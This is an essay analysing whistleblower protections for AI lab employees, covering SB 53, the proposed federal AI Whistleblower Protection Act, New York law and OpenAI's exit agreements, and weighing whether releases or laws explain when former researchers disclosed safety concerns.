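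Most resignation posts would fail this test because they don't describe a breach. Jan Leike's remark about "shiny products" and Jacob Coxon's forecast of human extinction are examples, although neither revealed much that a confidentiality agreement would cover. William Saunders's claim about GPT-4 is more likely to pass. The AI Act requires companies to protect their most capable models with adequate cybersecurity. If an employee in Europe discovered today that hundreds of colleagues could steal such a model, and the authorities ignored a report of it, the employee would have a decent argument for telling a journalist.

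### The federal bill

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would cover former employees and contractors, and forbid discrimination in the terms of "post-employment" as well as employment. That wording could plausibly stop a company from excluding a critic from share sales.

Saunders's testimony closely fits the bill's definition of a reportable security weakness, which covers any lapse that could allow advanced AI technology to be stolen, even if nobody has stolen it. Saunders had already left OpenAI when he testified to a Senate subcommittee, and the bill would protect former employees who give such information to any committee of Congress. But the bill does not list city councils, so it probably would not have protected the testimony that Coxon, Daniel Kokotajlo and Turner gave in New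 York.

A person could also report a breach of federal law or a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Luskin emphasised in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that people would not need to prove that anyone had broken the law. Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want Congress to remove the words about an appropriate response. Otherwise, a whistleblower would have to show both that the danger was real and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response.

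Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor and could go to federal court if the Secretary did not decide within 180 days. If they won, they would get their job back, twice their lost pay, and their legal costs. A company could not use a contract to take away these rights or force the person into arbitration, which OpenAI's old exit papers had required.

None of this is law yet. In July 2026, PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed the bill as in the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, and neither chamber appears to have passed it since. If Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

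### New York State and New York City

New York State's general whistleblower law was already broader than California's in one important way. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law. LawAI noted that a risk of significant harm to a single person can be enough. Since 2022 the law has also covered former employees and some contractors, and the public bodies they can report to include elected local ones. Someone who had worked for a lab in New York could therefore have told the City Council about such a danger with legal protection, but people who had worked for a lab elsewhere probably could not rely on the law.

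New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety rules for frontier developers, is useful alongside section 740 because each new legal duty gives employees something more specific to report than a general danger.

The City Council is considering a proposal, reported by ABC News, to give whistleblowers part of the fines from AI companies that violate laws. This would reward whistleblowers rather than protect them from dismissal. The SEC already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. If New York paid 30% of a $1 million fine, the maximum for a violation of SB 53, a whistleblower would get $300,000. Kokotajlo had risked equity worth about $1.7 million. The city would need much larger fines, or many of them, to cover a loss of that size.

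### The House Democrats' letter

The dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in October 2026 involved contact with outside safety organisations, which SB 53 does not list as recipients of protected disclosures. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to promise voluntarily that OpenAI would not fire whistleblowers for sharing safety information.

*Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar led the letter, which contained eleven sets of questions. The lawmakers asked what the three fired researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

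Before firing the three, OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones, as Constantin also noted, and found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal were set to delete messages automatically. Greenblatt then worked for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The setting does not show what was in the messages. People use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy as well as to hide misconduct, and Ilya Sutskever had sent his memo to OpenAI's directors in a disappearing email.

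The letter called the three "apparent whistleblowers", which may be fair in the everyday sense but doesn't settle their legal position. Even if they had warned an outside researcher about a catastrophic risk, SB 53 would not have protected that conversation. They also deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI, so their defence is that they were doing their jobs rather than whistleblowing.

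Another episode in the letter is closer to what SB 53 is meant to protect. Citing the *New York Times*, the lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. SB 53 protects warnings to managers if the employees are covered and the danger is serious enough.

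Casar had written to OpenAI before. According to Representative Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), both companies gave some information in response to an August letter from dozens of members, but less than the members had asked for. OpenAI's reply did not mention the two employees' warnings. The October letter set a deadline of 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply, though it may have answered privately. Twenty members writing on their own cannot subpoena the company.

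### How far protection should reach

Critics argue that the current laws leave too much to the companies. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Koch, Turner and Amber Scorah pointed out that OpenAI fired the three researchers in October, two days after its president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that committed companies to working with an independent auditor or evaluator. They also wrote that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks.

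The record on incidents is the stronger part of this argument because it doesn't depend on whose account of the firings is right. A company can sincerely want outside evaluators and still object to employees deciding what those evaluators see. Wang's dismissal over an executive's email doesn't fit the contrast very well either. But if companies disclose incidents late, the public has good reason to want another source.

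Gitau and colleagues identified several groups that even the federal bill would leave exposed. Employees of outside evaluators such as METR may see a lab misreport its test results, but the lab is not their employer. Workers on visas could lose the right to stay in the US along with their jobs. Staff whose equity has not yet vested can't be sure that "double back pay" includes it. Gitau and colleagues estimate that equity makes up 44% to 57% of an Anthropic engineer's pay, so it could be the largest part of the loss.

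They also want Congress to protect public disclosure in circumstances much like the EU directive's. They called direct public disclosure by employees unprecedented in the US, which overlooks government staff. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about cuts to security on flights. The federal bill doesn't give private-sector employees the same right, though. A similar right was the contentious request in "A Right to Warn". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) noted that the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell had endorsed that letter.

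The companies have good reason to keep model designs and security holes secret from thieves and hostile governments, and California's legislators partly agreed. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from the safety documents they publish, and requires the Attorney General to consider the same risks before passing on an employee's report.

OpenAI also says its staff can already raise concerns internally and with government agencies. SB 53 now requires the largest developers to have an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with directors every quarter. This improves on a hotline that a company can ignore or close. But the law doesn't specify who must run the channel, and LawAI warned that employees might not trust one run by the company's own lawyers. The law also doesn't explicitly forbid a company from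 trying to identify an anonymous reporter.

An internal channel can't help much when executives hear a warning and disagree with it, as they reportedly did before the Hugging Face break-in. The employee can then go to the Attorney General, who has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. If the danger is legal, publicity may be the only way left to pressure the company.

Joshua Achiam's objection to "A Right to Warn" still applies, since Gitau and colleagues would let an employee go public on a reasonable belief that the danger is imminent or that official channels are useless. Their proposal excludes classified information from this protection, but not trade secrets or security flaws. Congress could address much of this problem by adopting the EU's requirement that the disclosure be necessary. A former employee could then tell a newspaper that hundreds of engineers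 could have stolen a model, but would risk losing protection by explaining how.

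## How far the releases and the laws explain the change

William Saunders at first answered "no comment" when asked why he left OpenAI, but in June 2024 he gave an interview to TIME magazine. By then OpenAI had told him that it did not intend to enforce the non-disparagement agreement he had signed to keep the right to sell his equity. His case is the best evidence that the release led someone to speak publicly, though he still said that because of the interview he "might never be able to access vested equity worth millions of dollars".

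In the same few weeks, Vox exposed OpenAI's exit agreements, Jan Leike criticised the company in public, and other former staff organised an open letter. Any of these could have persuaded Saunders to talk. The timing of one interview isn't enough to show which did, but other people's cases can help.

In the table, "new detail" means checkable detail about a lab that was not in the person's first statement. The last column covers only American whistleblower laws written for AI companies, because the older general laws applied throughout the period.

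| Person | First statement | Bound by a non-disparagement clause? | Released | First new detail | AI whistleblower law then in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Spring 2024 | No, refused to sign | Not needed | 4 June 2024, newspaper interview | None |
| Aschenbrenner | None when OpenAI fired him in April 2024 | No, refused to sign | Not needed | 4 June 2024, podcast | None |
| Leike | 17 May 2024 | Not known | Not known | None found | None |
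| Sutskever | May 2024 | Yes, a mutual one, according to Piper | No | 1 October 2025, deposition | None |
| Saunders | June 2024, after "no comment" | Yes | By June 2024 | 17 September 2024, Senate | None |
| Hilton | June 2024, on joining an open letter | Yes | Mid-2024 | April 2026, magazine | SB 53 |
| Balaji | October 2024 | OpenAI had dropped its standard clause | Not needed | Already in the first statement | None |
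| Brundage | October 2024 | OpenAI had dropped its standard clause | Not needed | March 2025, posts on X | None |
| Campbell | Late 2024 | OpenAI had dropped its standard clause | Not needed | 7 May 2026, trial | SB 53 |
| Adler | January 2025 | OpenAI had dropped its standard clause | Not needed | October 2025, newspaper essay | None |
| Sharma | February 2026 | Not known | Not known | None found | SB 53 |
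| Hitzig | February 2026 | OpenAI had dropped its standard clause | Not needed | Already in the first statement | SB 53 |
| Turner | July 2026 | Not known | Not known | 5 October 2026, city council | SB 53 |
| Coxon | September 2026 | Not known | Not known | 5 October 2026, city council | SB 53 |
| Robinson | October 2026 | OpenAI had dropped its standard clause | Not needed | Already in the first statement | SB 53 |
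| Korbak, Wang and Balesni | October 2026 | Not known | Not known | Already in the first statement | SB 53 |

Ten people added detail later, counting Aschenbrenner, who had said nothing publicly when OpenAI fired him. Only Saunders and Hilton had signed OpenAI's standard papers and then received a release. Six of the ten added their detail before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

### The people OpenAI released

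If people talked because of the release, they should have voiced harsher opinions before they disclosed inside facts. Saunders's statements came in that order. In June he told TIME that Altman was "very uncomfortable with oversight and accountability", and pointed out that Altman sat on both the board and the safety committee that might have supervised him. The opinion was strong, but the memberships he cited were public. He waited until September to say that hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4, something the release did not entitle him to reveal.

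In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders had defined trade secrets as information that could help another organisation copy a system, and confidential information as anything non-public about the company, such as internal discussions. By these definitions, the existence of the security weaknesses was confidential but not a trade secret. The release did not address what deserved protection, and he seems to have followed his own view.

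Jacob Hilton waited much longer. He wrote about the weakness of voluntary commitments in June 2024, soon after his release, but he didn't remark in the *New Yorker* that people had ignored the breach in India until April 2026. If the clause had been the main thing stopping him, he would probably have mentioned the breach sooner. It is more likely that a reporter's question prompted the remark.

Beth Barnes, who signed the exit agreement and later received a partial release, has given the most direct account of how the agreement affected a signatory. She wrote under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that, as far as she could recall, worry about financial penalties had never influenced her decisions. She thought signing had probably had some effect, though, because she wanted a reputation for keeping her promises so that labs would trust her with confidential information, and that kind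 of restraint could continue after a release. She also said that many researchers wanted to be neutral experts rather than campaigners, a motive unrelated to contracts.

The former employee from 2017 who got permission to mention the agreement is the clearest case of someone crediting a release, but they used that permission only to talk about the agreement. Nobody in the table appears to have said that they revealed a safety problem because OpenAI had released them.

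### The people with no clause to escape

Miles Brundage, Rosie Campbell and Steven Adler provide a better test, because all three left after OpenAI had promised to drop the clause. They probably knew this, since the company had shared the release memo with current and former staff, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Releases Former Employees From Controversial Exit Agreements*. If the clause had been the main obstacle, we would expect them to have given their examples when they left. Instead, each made fairly general criticisms on leaving and more specific ones five to eighteen months later.

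Daniel Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner had never been bound, and they gave extensive detail less than two weeks after the release. When OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity, Kokotajlo got back equity he had already written off, so he had something to lose again when he spoke.

These two men's cases don't show how the average signatory would have behaved without a clause. Refusing to sign was expensive, so the people who refused were probably the ones who most wanted to talk. Geoffrey Irving is a more useful comparison because the timing of his departure happened to leave him free to speak. He left OpenAI before his "cliff", the date when an employee's first equity vests, so he had no vested equity to protect. During the board crisis of November 2023 he wrote a thread that another commenter on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* took as clear evidence that he was willing to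 disparage the company. His thread fits the idea that the clause was keeping other people quiet. But he is only one person, and plenty of people with strong opinions about Altman stayed silent that week for ordinary reasons.

Other people who were free to speak have added little. Cullen O'Keefe, who left to direct research at LawAI, said he was "not under any non-disparagement obligations to OpenAI", according to *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, a roundup on the Effective Altruism Forum. He doesn't seem to have given an account of what he saw there since. Gretchen Krueger, who was also free of the terms, joined the amicus brief of April 2025 and, less than two weeks later, an open letter about OpenAI's restructuring, as Fortune reported. Both were joint documents, and neither is known to describe an incident from her own work.

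The release also resulted partly from people speaking. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, credits Kokotajlo's public statement about refusing to sign OpenAI's exit terms with starting the wider conversation. Vox then published the terms, and OpenAI withdrew them within a week. Some of what followed in June may have come from that conversation, in which case it would have happened even if OpenAI had kept the clause.

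### Did the laws make a difference?

Kokotajlo told TIME in 2024 that existing whistleblower protections "don't apply here because this industry is not really regulated". That September, Saunders attached to his Senate testimony "A Right to Warn", which criticizes existing protections because they "focus on illegal activity". Both may have been a little too pessimistic, since general laws did cover some reports, but they made their disclosures believing that the law offered them very little.

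None of the people in the table appears to have cited a whistleblower statute when disclosing a safety problem. The closest case is the anonymous complaint to the SEC in July 2024, which relied on securities rules but was about OpenAI's contracts, not a safety problem.

The disclosures of 2024 influenced legislation more clearly than legislation influenced the researchers' later accounts. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), the controversy over the exit papers helped convince lawmakers and others that new legislation was necessary, which led to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The bill is still not law.

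Hilton, Campbell, Turner and Coxon all added detail after SB 53 took effect, but the law does not explain well why any of them did so. All four had left their labs, and the law does not mention former staff. They also spoke to a magazine, a jury and a city council, none of which SB 53 names as a recipient of disclosures.

The table can't show any confidential reports to California's Attorney General under SB 53, and the state's first summary of them is not due until January 2027.

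A law can also work by changing what employers do. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) examines states that stopped employers from firing people for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation for injuries. Injuries fell substantially, and the spread of these protections accounted for 14% of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. If SB 53 made a lab more careful about its reviews, employees would have less to disclose, and the law would look ineffective if judged by the number of whistleblowers. It is far too early to see this effect at AI companies, and skipped evaluations are much harder to count than injuries.

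Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that employees are often unaware of regulators' whistleblower programmes or doubt that the regulator will investigate. Ignorance of the law is a poor explanation for what the former lab researchers did, since they were campaigning for better whistleblower laws. But they may well have doubted that a regulator would investigate, because in 2024 no American regulator's main job was to check whether a lab had tested its models properly.

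### Questions, events, money and new jobs

New events explain Brundage's and Adler's later statements better than any contract or law. In both cases, OpenAI had just commented on their old work, which made a fact relevant that would have seemed random in a farewell post. The safety failures of 2026 likewise made what David Robinson said in his first statement relevant.

Coxon admitted to Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, probably because he was asked directly. But Saunders made his most specific claim in a prepared statement, before any senator had questioned him, so direct questions can't explain every case.

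Being compelled to testify did not by itself lead people to reveal much more. The New York council subpoenaed Kokotajlo and Turner, and both mostly repeated what they had already said. Sutskever revealed far more because Musk's lawyers had his memo and plenty of time to question him. His case also weakens the idea that releases were essential, since he was probably still under a non-disparagement agreement when he gave some of the most damaging evidence in the record.

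The effect of money is harder to judge because it could encourage either frankness or silence. Axios pointed out that other researchers, particularly from Google, had resigned over safety after years of work, and presumably after their shares had vested. People with vested shares have less to lose by being frank. But Saunders spoke while he thought he was risking millions, and Todor Markov attacked Altman's honesty while much of his savings was in OpenAI equity. Their cases show that the risk of losing money doesn't silence everyone, but not how many people it did silence, because those people aren't in the table.

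CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, published a less sympathetic view of "A Right to Warn". The critic said that the signatories could have started by "standing up on their own right now", and that such smart people would always find something else to do. They probably would find other work, but this criticism gives too little weight to the equity, which for Kokotajlo was most of what his family owned, and to the risk of being sued.

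A reward seems unlikely to have tempted many of these people. In *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos studied up to 1,168 people who filed lawsuits accusing companies of defrauding the US government. A typical payout was about $140,000. Kokotajlo had risked about twelve times that, and no AI law offered him even $140,000.

Some former researchers also took jobs that gave them a reason to talk or to keep quiet. Kokotajlo now runs an organisation that publishes forecasts, which probably explains why his later statements contain more of them. But his most detailed claims about OpenAI date from 2024. Leike and Markov went to Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, and only Markov is known to have added a sworn criticism. For people who joined an evaluator or a policy institute, the job may have discouraged criticism. One commenter on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*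 argued that people in such roles avoid disparaging companies so that they don't seem partisan. The post counted at least twelve former OpenAI employees working on AI policy and six on safety evaluations.

Legal advice could explain more than the public record shows. Barnes wrote that she had learned from recent advice that the whole exit agreement was probably unenforceable, and Lawrence Lessig represented the organisers of "A Right to Warn". A good lawyer can help a client make a meaningful claim while leaving out details that would create legal risk. Saunders's line about access controls reads a bit like such a claim, but this is a guess, because people rarely publish their lawyers' advice.

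### What studies of other workers found

The best outside evidence on gag clauses comes from reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers. In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022) studied three state laws that stopped employers from using contracts to hide unlawful conduct. The laws took effect in California in January 2019, New Jersey in March 2019 and Illinois in January 2020. The economists treated non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms together because companies often combine them.

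They compared how reviews changed in those three states with how they changed elsewhere. They then checked whether the change was larger in industries that used these agreements heavily. The agreements covered 41% of workers in construction, for example, and 70% in professional, scientific and technical services. This second comparison matters because something else could have made Californians' reviews more negative in 2019, but it would be unlikely to affect mainly the industries that used the agreements most.

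The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) gives the final figures. Average ratings fell by about 6%, and mentions of harassment rose by 24%. The section of the review for an employer's bad points got about 8% longer, while the section for its good points stayed the same length. One would expect this pattern if the contracts had been holding criticism back.

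That makes it reasonable to believe OpenAI's clause silenced some people. But nobody could detect an 8% increase in criticism among only ten researchers, whose first statements ranged from a single line to a long essay.

Sockin and colleagues also found that the effects came mostly from first-time reviewers. If OpenAI's release worked the same way, it mainly led new people to speak, some of them anonymously, rather than leading earlier speakers to give longer accounts. A table of people with two statements to compare would miss most of these new speakers. This is probably the best reason not to dismiss the release based on the table alone.

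The working paper found that reviewers also became about 20% less likely to hide details such as their job title. "A Right to Warn" is loosely consistent with this. Most of the signatories who had left OpenAI gave their names, but none who still worked there did. OpenAI's release had reduced the risk for former staff, while current staff could still lose their jobs. Some former staff would have signed by name even without the release.

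News coverage of gag clauses peaked around the time the laws passed, and the working paper attributed 20% to 30% of the effects on Glassdoor ratings and concealment to this attention. The scandal over the film producer Harvey Weinstein had a similar but temporary effect on reviews more than a year before the laws passed. OpenAI's release also came during a scandal at the company, so some of the people who spoke in June 2024 may have been responding more to the news coverage than to the release itself.

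The three laws were also narrower than the release, since they protected only statements about unlawful conduct, and most complaints about AI safety concern legal conduct. But they bound every employer in the state, while the release was OpenAI's promise about its own contracts, made to people who had just lost trust in the company.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied the financial cost of retaliation more directly. They found that when a state greatly increased unemployment benefits, making job loss less financially damaging, employees sent the regulator more complaints about workplace safety. Inspections then found more violations and led to larger penalties overall, so at least some of the extra complaints seem to have been well founded. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor staff relations.

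An unemployment cheque would mean little to a researcher with millions of dollars in equity and offers from other labs. The closest equivalent is OpenAI's promise not to cancel vested equity, which removed a much larger threat. The study supports the idea that such a promise can lead people to report real problems. But its workers were complaining to an inspector about a particular site, which is rather different from talking to a journalist about a lab's culture.

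### Are details that appear late less reliable?

A lawyer who wants to discredit a witness will often ask why they didn't mention something earlier. Aileen Oeberst tested whether details added later deserve this suspicion, using an incident staged in front of law students in Germany. A young man walked into the room before class, unplugged the projector and tried to steal it. Twenty-seven students wrote down what they remembered immediately and again a week later. A hidden camera recorded the incident, so Oeberst could check every detail.

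In the second round, 22 of the 27 students added at least one detail they had left out the first time. On average, 71% of each student's new details were correct, compared with 92% of the details they gave both times. Other law students had guessed that only 22% to 26% of the new details would be correct. In an earlier experiment with a film, 84% of the new details were correct, while people had expected 19%.

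The experiment is a reason not to dismiss Saunders or Campbell merely because they took months or years to mention something. But its 71% figure should not be treated as the probability that their claims are true. The students were honestly trying to remember everything both times, whereas former researchers usually left things out by choice. Saunders presumably knew about OpenAI's security problems on the day he resigned, so his omission may have had nothing to do with memory.

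The researchers also waited far longer than a week. Campbell testified in 2026 about a test from 2022, and had read or heard other people's accounts in the meantime. Oeberst noted that media coverage makes real events hard to study, since nobody can tell a recovered memory from something the witness saw in the news. Two stories can also easily merge, as when the India test was confused with the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo.

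None of the students stood to gain from a conviction, either, but a former researcher may want to see a law passed, a rival do well or a reputation restored. Outside confirmation, such as Microsoft's about the India test, is a better guide to an account's reliability than how long after the events it was given.

### What silence can tell us

This evidence leaves out the people who never spoke. That could bias the table against the releases as an explanation, because anyone the clause silenced would not appear in it. But their silence may not be due to a contract, since most people who leave a job never criticise it in public, whether or not they have signed anything.

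In 2024, one commenter on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* thought it unfair to accuse former employees in positions of public trust without clear evidence that the non-disparagement agreement had affected what they said. Another asked how anyone could get such evidence, since someone who obeyed the agreement would look the same as someone with nothing bad to say.

A third reply described a case that might count as evidence. Someone in a position of trust would have to make a judgement about OpenAI and would say something bland. It would later turn out that they probably knew something bad and had kept quiet because of the non-disparagement agreement rather than ordinary confidentiality.

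Sutskever comes closest to passing this test, given his earlier memo and warm farewell. But the memo was a private message about internal matters, so confidentiality could also explain his silence, and it isn't clear that he had signed his mutual agreement when he wrote the farewell. His case shows that a bland statement can leave out a great deal, but it doesn't establish that the contract was the reason.

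The post proposed another way to learn from silence. If most former employees announced that OpenAI had released them, people could suspect that the few who said nothing were still bound. This works badly if released people also keep quiet, as many did.

A release can matter to the person who gets it even if it produces no public criticism. Stanford's Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026) described a "liberation effect" after California's STAND Act limited secret settlements in assault and harassment cases. Survivors who had been forced into silence described isolation, trouble finding jobs and fear that someone would enforce the agreement. Leaving an AI lab is not comparable to surviving an assault, but a researcher also benefits from being able to tell a new employer or a friend why they left, and a search for public statements would miss that benefit.

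Journalists who approached OpenAI's former staff both before and after May 2024 could do the most to settle the question, by counting how many refused to talk each time and how many gave their contract as the reason. Kelsey Piper, who was in touch with some of them at both times, may already have part of the answer in her notes.
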